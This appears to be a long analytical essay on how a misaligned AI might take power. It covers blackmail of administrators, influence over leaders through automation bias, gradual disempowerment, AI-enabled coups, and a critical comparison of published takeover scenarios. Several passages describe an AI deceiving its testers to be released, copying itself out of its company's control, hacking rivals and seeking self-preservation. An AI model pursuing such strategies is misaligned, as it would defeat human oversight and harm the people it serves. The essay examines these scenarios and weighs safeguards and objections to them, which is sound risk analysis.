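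Blackmail is most likely to work when the target can comply alone, quickly and without anyone asking why. Johnson would have had to explain to his colleagues why he had cancelled a planned replacement, and they could have gone ahead without him. An administrator who can approve an access request with one click doesn't have to explain it to anyone. Approving the request would also give the system something new to threaten the administrator with, and its next demand could be larger. But a blackmailed administrator, unlike a paid helper or a devoted user, wants the system gone, and every demand adds another reason to confess.

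## Could an AI system act through leaders and officials?

An AI system that won over the director of a waterworks wouldn't have to persuade, bribe or blackmail the operator at the valve, because the director would give the operator the instruction. The same applies to governments. Several heads of government already say they consult chatbots, though nobody has shown that an AI system has steered any of them towards its own aims.

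### One person instead of thousands

Bengio and colleagues argue that where power is heavily concentrated, an AI system would only need to influence the leaders, because the leaders can influence everyone under them. In their example, a dictator furthers the AI's goals in exchange for technological or political advantages. The dictator may know that the other party is an AI.

A single success would be worth as much as the argument assumes, but it would be harder to achieve. A method of persuasion that works on 1% of people would find about 100 helpers in a ministry with 10,000 staff, but would have a 99% chance of failing with the minister. An AI system targeting leaders can't look for someone who is already willing, which seemed the most promising approach in the petition experiments.

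Bengio and colleagues expect a deal between people and a self-preserving AI to last only until the AI no longer needs the people. A secure ruler who understood this would probably refuse to trade, or seize the AI's computers and take the technology without a bargain, but a ruler who expects to lose power next month risks much less by accepting.

An AI system could use a leader's authority to pursue its aims in three ways. It could deceive the leader, for example with a forged intelligence report. It could become an adviser whose recommendations the leader usually follows. Or a government could formally authorize it to make decisions, which officials would carry out as they would a minister's. Only deception requires manipulation. An adviser could give true reasons for everything it recommends and still influence the leader by choosing which options to mention.

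People have already used AI tools to try to deceive officials. In the summer of 2025, someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. US officials said the attempts failed. Senior people have staff who check who is calling and can call back to confirm.

### Suspicious rulers and disobedient officials

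Bengio and colleagues also repeat an earlier argument that autocracies are more likely to take unwarranted risks and make mistakes that help a rogue AI, because they lack certain checks and balances. In a democracy, a court, a parliament or a newspaper may stop a leader who has accepted bad advice.

But autocrats have good reason to be suspicious of anyone close to them. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders removed 205 of them, about two-thirds. Many rulers therefore keep several security services and have them watch each other. A new adviser with unusual influence would have rivals eager to expose it.

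An autocrat's fear of insiders is a weaker protection than it first appears, since distrust of people could also make AI more attractive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) lists enhanced control among the reasons for states to adopt AI, because AI systems that a state successfully controls don't build their own power bases, take bribes or challenge authority out of conviction. A dictator who trusts none of his generals might trust software, particularly if his own engineers run it.

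Rival advisers protect a leader only if they judge independently. Suppose each of three advisers has a 30% chance of noticing that a recommendation is slanted. If they work independently, there is about a 34% chance that all three miss it. If they all check it with the same chatbot that produced it, the chance that all three miss it could be close to 70%.

A leader whom an AI system has completely won over still needs other people to obey. In August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The head of the special forces said he had disobeyed an order to drag legislators out because he thought it was illegal. Yoon denied giving such an order. The legislators voted to end martial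 law within hours.

Refusals like these are most likely when the order is plainly outrageous. Few officials would refuse an order to approve a data centre or buy a particular company's software, and orders like these might be enough to achieve an AI system's goals.

### Leaders who ask chatbots

In an August 2025 interview, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he used AI tools "quite often" for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite (quoted in Danh (2025), *AI in government?*). Emmanuel Macron told French television that he uses AI for many purposes but doesn't let it make his decisions, according to Mail.ru's *Макрон признался, что регулярно пользуется ИИ-инструментами*.

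Європейська правда's *Прем’єр Естонії розповів, що використовує ШІ у своїй роботі* (2026) reports that Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, has AI summarise articles, look for connections and alert him when certain events occur. He warned that the output can read smoothly and still be wrong. Such a system has influence even if it recommends nothing, because it affects what he hears about. A missed alert is harder for him to detect than a wrong summary, which he can check against the article.

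South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said before taking office that he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. In October 2026, he published an answer from Google's Gemini to support his view that the heads of investigative agencies could attend cabinet meetings. His office said he had used it to verify legal facts, not to make a government decision. The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026) reports that opposition legislator Na Kyung-won also asked Gemini and got a warning that one justification for the practice could threaten the agencies' political neutrality. She accused Lee of framing his question to get the answer he wanted.

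If she was right, Gemini was agreeing with the president more than influencing him. A chatbot that tends to agree with whoever is asking can make a leader overconfident, but it can't push governments consistently in one direction. A deliberate slant could still be hard to detect. The Korea Times cites researchers who point out that chatbots can answer identical questions differently, so one odd answer would not be enough to reveal it.

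Other leaders use AI less, or say less about it. Donald Trump told reporters that he uses it but declined to say how. Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) reports that neither Britain's technology secretary nor its AI minister had used chatbots for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025, although the previous technology secretary had used ChatGPT for policy advice. This is good evidence that chatbots have access to some leaders, but we can infer little from it about how often leaders follow a chatbot's advice, because none has published how often a chatbot changed a decision.

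### Governments that give AI systems a title

In September 2025, Albania's parliament approved a cabinet that included an AI "minister" called Diella. The state's information agency, AKSHI, had built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, originally as a chatbot for the government's online services portal. The prime minister, Edi Rama, promised that public tenders would become completely free of corruption. But he said the government was delegating only fast data processing to Diella, not final decisions, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026).

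A year later, Diella had a minister's title but very few duties. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) cites a Balkan Investigative Reporting Network investigation that found Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. The head of the procurement agency said the project was "still in development" and that its technical specifications were barely finished. In October 2026, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, the economy minister was still announcing the use of AI in procurement as a future step.

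Prosecutors had the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the agency behind Diella, placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders, though ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella to do this. The opposition has asked the Constitutional Court to rule that only real people can hold government office, arguing that an algorithm can't answer to citizens. Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht* notes that AKSHI reports directly to the prime minister, who joked that Diella was his daughter and very loyal to her father. If Diella ever chose the winners of tenders, whoever controlled AKSHI could influence the choice, and so could anyone who broke into the agency's computers.

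The United Arab Emirates announced in June 2025 that a national AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026. The announcement gave the system a title but didn't say what would happen when ministers disagreed with its advice.

Governments have given consequential decisions to much simpler software. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts automatically by spreading people's yearly income evenly over the year, which gave wrong results for anyone with irregular work. A federal judge later found the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 430,000 people. The software deceived no one; officials kept it running for years despite complaints and legal doubts. People who received the demands had to prove the calculation was wrong.

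### How readily do people follow a machine?

An adviser's power depends on how often people accept its bad advice. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow an automated aid even when other evidence contradicts it.

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid made a recommendation that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time. But the participants were students doing a tedious task with no lives at stake.

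Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a hypothetical personnel decision after seeing a prediction that conflicted with other information. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. This is evidence against special deference to machines, but an AI system could still have a lot of influence over a minister who trusted it as much as a human expert. The civil servants may also have been unusually wary, because they took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had used a discriminatory algorithm against parents claiming childcare benefits.

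Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, but the result suggests that a short training course could make an official more trusting of AI without making them better at spotting its errors.

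Real decisions don't always follow the laboratory pattern. A 2011 law required Kentucky's judges to consider a computed risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that judges changed their practice at first, then drifted back towards their old habits. Judges have long experience, their own views about defendants and some time to think.

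Military officers often have less time. During the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries operated largely automatically and that their crews had learned to trust the software.

Newer decision-support systems analyze large amounts of intelligence data and suggest targets. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, citing unnamed intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the person was male. The officers also said the army knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong, or up to 3,700 people if that rate held for the whole list. The army denied using AI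 to identify militants and said that analysts verified targets independently.

If the officers' account is accurate, their approval was a formality. A misaligned system in Lavender's position could have added names without persuading anyone, because the officers spent too little time on each name to question it. Such systems also reduce the number of people who might object. Researchers at Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people using the US Army's Maven system could do targeting work that took about 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

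The experiments and cases together suggest that people check a machine's advice less when they are busy, the machine is usually right, and nobody blames them for agreeing with it. An AI system that aimed to gain influence could make considerable progress by giving excellent advice for years.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues think humans could lose control of their governments even if no AI system planned it. They observe that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them to pay taxes, staff the police and the army, and write and apply the law. If AI systems took over this work, voting might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

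Their closest precedent is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can ignore its citizens. As a hypothetical example, if a state gets 80% of its revenue from taxing people's work, a strike by a tenth of the workforce costs it 8% of its revenue. If revenue from AI companies' profits replaces most of that tax and the share falls to 20%, the same strike costs the state 2%, so workers have less bargaining power.

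Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose most of their influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Competition drives both. A country that insisted on human officials and soldiers might fall behind one that didn't, much as a company with expensive human managers might lose to a rival without them.

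Institutions can check each other. For example, voters could have the state regulate or tax companies that served people badly. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can also influence the state and the public, as the tobacco industry did when it spent decades using its money to shape laws and attitudes. They add that solving a problem in one institution can create a weakness in another. If the state taxed AI companies and used the money to support everyone, people would keep their income but depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

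This reply shows that checks can fail, but not that they will. Many governments did eventually restrict tobacco, against a rich industry's wishes. Kulveit and colleagues' better answer is that all the institutions would be under pressure to automate at once. Tobacco companies created no such pressure because they weren't offering a replacement for civil servants.

Another objection is that people with loyal AI systems could ask them for warnings. A voter's assistant could explain an incomprehensible bill, and a union's could work out what its members were about to lose. This would help people notice the problem, and Kulveit and colleagues think failing to notice it is a large part of what might go wrong. It would help less if people understood the problem but had nothing left to bargain with. They would keep most of their leverage if technological progress stalled while states still needed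 human workers and soldiers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress as an assumption they share.

### Coups without soldiers

Alt and colleagues warn that armies that replaced soldiers with machines would let a plotter stage a coup with very few accomplices. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, applies the same argument to civil servants and the staff of AI companies. It focuses mainly on human plotters, such as a head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company.

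Forethought identifies three sources of risk. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone. Someone inside an AI company could build in a secret loyalty, which AI systems would pass on when they designed their successors. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

The claim about cooperation applies most directly to soldiers. Forethought points out that even dictators rely on others, and that reluctance to follow illegal orders has been a crucial check on power. About half of the 457 coup attempts that the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted between 1950 and 2010 failed. Suppose a plot needs six commanders and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all six cooperate is about 53%. If obedient machines replace five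 of them, that chance rises to 90%.

The calculation understates how much human soldiers help prevent coups, because their refusals aren't independent. Forethought explains that coup attempts are rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. A plotter who can't predict who will refuse may never attempt a coup. Machines would remove that uncertainty if the plotter could test their obedience in advance.

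A plotter wouldn't have to automate the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. But all the risks Forethought describes depend on AI far more capable than today's, and the military routes mostly also require autonomous forces that can fully replace soldiers. Armed machines still depend on human crews, who could also refuse to work, though a mechanic who stops work the day after a coup is a much weaker check than a soldier who won't fire.

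Designers could have military AI systems refuse illegal orders, as soldiers sometimes do. Forethought recommends rules against AI systems helping with coups, and recommends that armies buy the systems from several suppliers so that no one person can direct enough of them to seize power. It also expects commanders to be reluctant to let a machine judge which orders are legal. That reluctance would be reasonable, because a system able to refuse a president's illegal orders could also refuse legal ones, and if the system were misaligned, its refusals would serve its own aims.

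The coup plotters Forethought describes also give a misaligned AI system a way to take power with very little persuasion. A general who believed his AI forces were loyal might order the coup himself and replace the officers who could have resisted with machines. Forethought thinks such a coup might succeed until the AI systems took power from him.

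## How do published takeover scenarios use the two channels?

Most published AI takeover scenarios begin with people helping the AI system and end with machines doing the work. A coup by the plotting general in Forethought's scenario would follow the same order. The order matters for safety because it affects who could still stop the plan and when.

### Six accounts of a takeover

The oldest account is Eliezer Yudkowsky's laboratory-order story, which Grace quoted as a classic in her 2014 request for scenarios. An AI system learns to design proteins that do particular jobs and orders the materials by email from commercial laboratories. It then gets someone to combine the deliveries by paying, blackmailing or fooling them. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that takes instructions and builds better machines. One commenter objected that the story gave no good reason to think an AI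 could solve protein folding. That objection is weaker now, because by 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of many proteins accurately. But predicting a protein's shape is still far from designing a molecular machine that builds others on command.

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives a list instead of a story, with eleven entries that include hacking, money, human labour, social influence, automated infrastructure and destructive capacity. He wrote the list partly to show what would hold an AI system back. For example, developing new technology can take laboratories, workers and physical experiments, and people tend to notice large facilities.

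80,000 Hours turned Carlsmith's list into seven techniques and added two stories. In one, from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, people give AI systems goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer complaints about the police. The systems learn to suppress complaints, and people gradually lose the ability to correct them. In the other, from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, researchers test a self-improving system in isolation, find nothing wrong and connect it to the internet. The system had behaved well only so that they would release it. After an economic boom, everyone suddenly dies.

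In *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, the pseudonymous writer Roko (2023) set out to describe a takeover without exotic technology. An AI system advises the company that runs it, and the company keeps the system secret to protect its lead. Meanwhile, the system hacks rival companies and installs copies of itself. It persuades one company to let it build robots, which all the great powers soon use in their economies and armies. By then it controls what human experts see on their screens, as Stuxnet did at Natanz, and it can kill people with drones, robots or a virus. Roko thinks automating the economy would be harder than killing people.

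*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast that gives dates for events and has two endings. In the "race" ending, the US government uses a misaligned AI system throughout the military and the civil service, and the system persuades people that national security requires wider use, according to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025). American and Chinese AI systems then negotiate a peace that serves their own goals. Robot factories multiply, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

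According to SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book begins when a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, an advanced reasoning model. Sable gets copies of itself out of Galvanic's control, then acquires money and human helpers. A pandemic follows, and robots take over much of the work. A 40-minute video version simplified several plot points, including the pandemic's multiple waves, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

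In the table, "software" marks a step that happens only on computers, and "machines" marks a physical step that no person carries out. "Open" marks a step that combines the channels or could use either.

| Account | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory order | Software: the AI designs proteins | People: laboratories fill its orders | People: a helper combines the deliveries | Machines: molecular machines build better ones |
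| 80,000 Hours, measurable goals | People: companies and states hand over decisions | Software: the systems block corrections | Open: they build up destructive capacity | Open: they use cyberattacks, weapons, or hired or coerced people |
| 80,000 Hours, single system | People: researchers connect the AI to the internet | Machines: it improves automated machines worldwide | Open: it secretly makes a weapon | Open: it uses the weapon |
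| *Stuxnet, not Skynet* | People: a company follows its advice | Software: it hacks rival companies | People: companies and armies adopt its robots | Machines: drones, robots or an automated laboratory kill people |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | People: officials put it to work in government | People: it persuades them to use it more widely | Open: people and AI build robot factories | Machines: the robot economy no longer needs people, and the AI kills them |
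| Sable | Software: copies leave the company | People: it recruits helpers | Open: a pandemic spreads | Machines: robots replace workers |
| Carlsmith's list (no order) | Software: hacking | People: labour and social influence | Machines: automated infrastructure | Open: destructive capacity |

### Early helpers and late machines

People help the AI system in the first two steps of all six stories. Machines carry out the last step in four of them, and the other two, from 80,000 Hours, leave the ending open. Carlsmith's list is unordered, but he says an AI system's need for human labour depends on how much flexible automated infrastructure it controls.

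This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If a story starts in today's world, the AI has few capable robots to work with, and if it ends with everyone dead, the last step can't depend on human workers for long. A story that does both will probably use people early and machines late, whether or not a real takeover would. The accounts also aren't independent. 80,000 Hours based its techniques on Carlsmith's list, Carlsmith drew on Bostrom, and Yudkowsky contributed to two of the stories.

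The tasks that people are given in the stories are more informative. Only the laboratory order and Sable rely on helpers who do a job for a stranger, like the people Russian handlers recruited online. In the other four, engineers, executives and officials mostly do legal work that they think will bring them profit or security. For example, a general accepts robots without a bribe because his rivals already have them. If these four stories are a better guide, research on how readily officials trust software matters more than research on bribery and blackmail.

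One exception to the pattern is the route that jimrandomh proposed in Grace's thread, which goes from hacked computers straight to factory robots, without a human helper. Another commenter there suggested that an AI could design a factory that copies itself, and thought this might be the only method that needed no human assistance, although the same commenter had just said that it would be easy to find an entrepreneur to build the factory.

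In some scenarios, the AI relies on people to the end. In one from Grace's thread, an AI gives such good advice that the people who follow it outcompete everyone else, until the AI effectively runs the world. Carlsmith notes that an AI system might gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. In Roko's variation, the AI starts a war and gives one side a booby-trapped weapon, so that a human soldier carries out the final attack.

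If dangerous machines come late in a takeover, people could stop it by keeping control of them. A commenter on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* argued that Roko had in effect conceded this, because his AI can't kill everyone without robot factories, drones or facilities for making viruses. The commenter concluded that governments should regulate dangerous uses rather than intelligence itself. This is a good objection to the claim that a clever enough program is dangerous merely because it exists, but a weaker one to Roko's story, in which people give up control of the machines one profitable step at a time. A rule against giving up control would have to hold despite competition between companies and between armies.

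The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that an AI system wouldn't need robots to take control. He pointed out that the most damaging people in history were not the strongest. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan used words to convince millions of others to fight for them. These examples show that words can do great harm, but they are a poor guide to how often such attempts succeed, because most agitators who attracted no followers have been forgotten. The three men also needed soldiers and farmers for as long as they ruled, so Ord's examples fit the beginnings of the stories in the table much better than the endings, in which the AI system can do without people.

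### Putting a number on a story

A forecaster can estimate the probability of a scenario by multiplying the chances of its steps, as with the five links from access to persistence. Suppose, using numbers invented to keep the arithmetic simple, that there are three possible routes to a takeover, each with four steps, and every step has a 50% chance of success. Each route then has a 6.25% chance of success (0.5⁴). If the routes are independent, the chance that all three fail is about 82.4% (0.9375³), so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 17.6%.

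In practice, the routes probably overlap, since almost any plan requires the AI system to escape notice for a while and find someone or something to carry out its instructions. Suppose all three routes share the first two steps, and the system has a 25% chance of completing both. If it does, it has a 25% chance of completing the last two steps of each route, so at least one route succeeds about 57.8% of the time (1 − 0.75³). The overall chance is 25% of 57.8%, or about 14.5%.

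With only three routes, sharing steps makes little difference to the chance that at least one succeeds. With 20 routes, that chance is about 72% if they are independent, but at most 25% if they all share the first two steps. So people who argue that an AI system would have countless routes to power also need to argue that the routes don't all depend on the same early steps.

A safeguard also helps most at a shared step. If it cuts the chance of one shared step from 50% to 10%, the total in the three-route example falls from 14.5% to about 2.9%. The same cut to a later step on a single route lowers the total only to about 11.6%. Yudkowsky and Soares consider two safeguards in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*. Governments could require every DNA synthesis laboratory to check its orders for known dangers, and a huge effort on internet security could make it harder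 for AI systems to hide code. Laboratory checks would affect only the routes that use a laboratory. Better internet security would affect more of the stories, including Sable and *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, but it would do little in *AI 2027*, where officials install the AI themselves.

Carlsmith also multiplies probabilities, but he doesn't have to count routes. He considers six claims about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

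| Claim | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building attractive ones that will | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
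| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The fifth claim covers every route, so Carlsmith doesn't have to guess whether an AI system would use robots, bribes or something nobody has thought of. But this also makes the 40% hard to check. If next year's models are much better at persuading people but no better at handling objects, readers can't use his argument to work out how much to change the number.

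Carlsmith warns against taking the figures too seriously. When he put in low and high estimates for each claim, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The result can also depend on how finely an author divides the argument. Someone who gives each claim 80% because they are reluctant to go higher will get about 26% with six claims and about 7% with twelve. Carlsmith tried a version with only three claims and again got about 5%, but he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent, so this was not an independent check. He also calls the product a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the claims were false. The estimate is one person's judgement, and he adds that the people he talks to most about the subject are unusually worried about it.

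Adding detail makes a story less likely but can make it seem more likely. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another group estimated the probability of the break alone and gave a lower figure. That can't be right, because the break occurs in every case where both events occur. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that any particular AI scenario is less likely than the overall risk. A reader may still finish a vivid story about drones with a higher estimate than the argument supports.

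### Scary stories

The critics in Grace's thread objected to missing assumptions, a more basic problem than implausible details. Lumifer made this objection by accusing her of asking for scary stories. An author who doesn't have to say what the AI can do or what technology exists can remove any obstacle when the plot requires it.

Another commenter made the point with a parody set in 1920. An AI does arithmetic over the telephone more cheaply than any human clerk, ends up doing the calculations for every big company and takes over the world. In reality, many companies got calculating machines and nobody took over. The parody exposes a weakness in many takeover stories, where only the AI gets new technology. Carlsmith avoids this mistake, because he expects a power-seeking AI to face better defences than those of 2021, some of them using AI. He also points out that doing better than the best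 human workers isn't the same as being able to do anything.

A third critic proposed testing a takeover plan by asking whether the US National Security Agency (NSA) could carry it out. The NSA has tens of thousands of skilled staff, enormous computing power and secret ways into other people's systems, so if the plan wouldn't work for the NSA, the critic saw little reason to think it would work for an AI. Defenders replied that the NSA can't quickly multiply its staff by taking over computers, and that its employees would refuse to go too far beyond its mission. These are real differences, and human refusal has stopped coups, but they help an AI only with steps that would otherwise fail for lack of obedient minds. A million obedient copies of an AI still couldn't run a country's farms and power stations against the will of the people who work there, unless they also had machines to do the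 work.

One commenter tried to supply the missing rules. The AI could have any skill that any human has ever had, never tire or make mistakes, and do many things at once, but each activity had to be something a person could plausibly do. By these rules, earning money online and renting computers looked easy. It was harder to judge whether the AI could recruit a secret organisation whose members never discover who leads it. Each action seemed possible, but the commenter thought the whole plan sounded as magical as nanotechnology. The plan has the same weakness as secret work split among 50 hired people, which is unlikely to succeed as a whole even if each piece is likely to.

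### What a story has to prove

A takeover scenario can be useful even if it is unlikely. A commenter on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* distinguished forecasting from exploratory engineering, in which an author works out whether something is possible under stated assumptions, even if hardly anyone expects those assumptions to hold. For example, an engineer can show that a bridge could span a strait without predicting that anyone will build it.

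Roko was answering sceptics who found it inconceivable that AI could end humanity. One story with no impossible step is enough to refute that claim, but not the claim that a takeover is unlikely. A story about a vastly superhuman system also doesn't address the narrower question some sceptics ask, which is how a particular model would do it. One reader pointed out that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Roko quotes, had asked how GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 would kill everyone.

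80,000 Hours defends worrying about AI without a definite story of how a takeover would happen by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Someone in 1945 would have got almost everything wrong about how the nuclear threat would develop, from the fall of the Soviet Union to the tension between India and Pakistan, but would still have been right to worry. The comparison is persuasive about how hard politics is to predict, but by the end of 1945 everyone knew that the bomb worked, whereas people disagree about whether an AI system could take over. 80,000 Hours also mentions 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction without knowing what a weapon would look like. That comparison is closer, but it is a selective example, since people remember Szilard's idea partly because it turned out to be right.

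A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the 80,000 Hours article argued that sudden and slow takeovers both face problems. A sudden takeover has to work the first time, although nobody has ever tested a plan to defeat all of humanity at once. A slow one gives other AI systems time to appear, and they may have different goals and treat the first system as their main rival. The commenter added that an AI system needs electricity more than people do, and that almost all military equipment still has some manual parts.

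The slow stories include an answer to the problem of rivals. Roko's AI secretly copies itself into competing companies or makes a deal with their systems, and the American and Chinese AIs in *AI 2027* also make a deal. Both answers add a step, since one system has to get past the others' security or the systems have to be able to trust each other. The critic's point about testing is harder to answer. Bostrom's system could rehearse in simulation, but a simulation of eight billion people and their governments would contain mistakes that the system could find only by acting in the real world.

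### A stronger player's moves

Many defenders of the takeover argument don't think they should have to describe a scenario. One commenter in Grace's thread refused to outline one, saying there were too many to count, and argued that a system that needed any particular technology to take over wouldn't be a superintelligence. Others use a chess analogy: a beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the grandmaster, but the beginner can predict who will win. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares present their Sable story only as an example and say that nobody can know how events would unfold.

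Two critics in the 2014 thread called this use of superintelligence a "fully general counterargument", meaning a reply that works against any objection. If a critic shows that one route is blocked, the defender can always say that the AI would find another. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made the charge in the title of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their critique of the 2025 book. 80,000 Hours includes the critique in a list of responses in *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*

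The chess comparison shows that a claim can be testable even when the moves are unpredictable. Chess players have ratings, and a player rated d points above an opponent should score on average 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point. With a lead of 800 points, that is about 0.99. A few dozen games would show if the formula was badly wrong, even though it doesn't predict individual moves.

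Chess ratings assume that both players start with the same pieces, and nobody has a rating for an AI system playing against humanity. Even the best chess program would lose to a competent amateur if it began with only its king and pawns, and an AI system on a rented computer starts with far fewer resources than the governments it would have to beat. The defenders therefore mainly need to establish how much extra intelligence makes up for a given lack of resources, which the chess comparison can't show.

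Supporters of the claim could make it testable by saying how capable the system is, what it starts with and what it should be able to achieve. They could predict, for example, that stronger models will beat trained defenders on a simulated network even when the defenders have studied every published method of attack. It would count against the claim if models kept improving at other tasks but their success rate against such defenders stopped rising, whereas repeated wins by methods the defenders hadn't foreseen would support it, at least for computer networks. Similar tests of persuasion or robot control would need their own opponents and rules.

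*AI 2027* can be tested differently, by comparing its dates and numbers with events. For example, it puts the leading AI company's 2026 revenue at $35 billion and includes a protest against AI by 10,000 people in Washington. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say his earlier scenario, written in 2021, got many things wrong but correctly predicted broad controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Successes like these are a reason to take his near-term forecasts seriously. They are much weaker evidence about whether an AI system could capture a government, since forecasting spending and technology accurately doesn't require any view on that. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe their forecasts up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the later ones, and all the takeover steps come after 2026. In November 2025 they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year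 for human-level AI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

The most extreme version of the defenders' claim is that a sufficiently intelligent system would win from any starting position. No experiment on existing models could refute this, because a defender could always say the model wasn't intelligent enough. The claim might still be true, but a long list of takeover stories doesn't make it more likely, since its defenders would believe it just as firmly if every story turned out to be impossible.

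## Could an AI system manage without human labour?

An AI system that killed everyone today would soon stop running. People mine the quartz for its chips, operate the factories that make them, keep the power stations going and replace failed parts in the data centres. Takeover scenarios in which everyone dies require machines that can do all this work, and no such machines exist yet. This dependence, which sceptics often treat as a safeguard, may not last, and in the meantime an AI system could use human workers.

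### What would fail first

If everyone died tonight, power stations would begin to shut down within hours or days, as fuel ran low and small faults built up. Many data centres keep enough diesel to run for a day or two. One with its own solar panels and batteries might last for months, until something like a cooling pump broke. The chips would outlast most of the equipment around them. If 10% of the working chips failed each year, about 35% of the original chips would still work after ten years (0.9 to the tenth power).

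An AI system would therefore need robots for the power supply almost immediately but could do without new chips for years. It would need that time, because chip factories are probably among the hardest places to run without people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee, 2026), the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that are hard to write down. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a capable enough system could learn the rest by trial and error. But this would be slow, since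 a wafer typically spends months in the factory.

Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, calls the end point a self-sufficient AI population: AI systems that, together with their chips, power supply and robots, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. AI systems that cared about surviving would have to reach this point before killing the last person, since otherwise they would stop working. In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient population was more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

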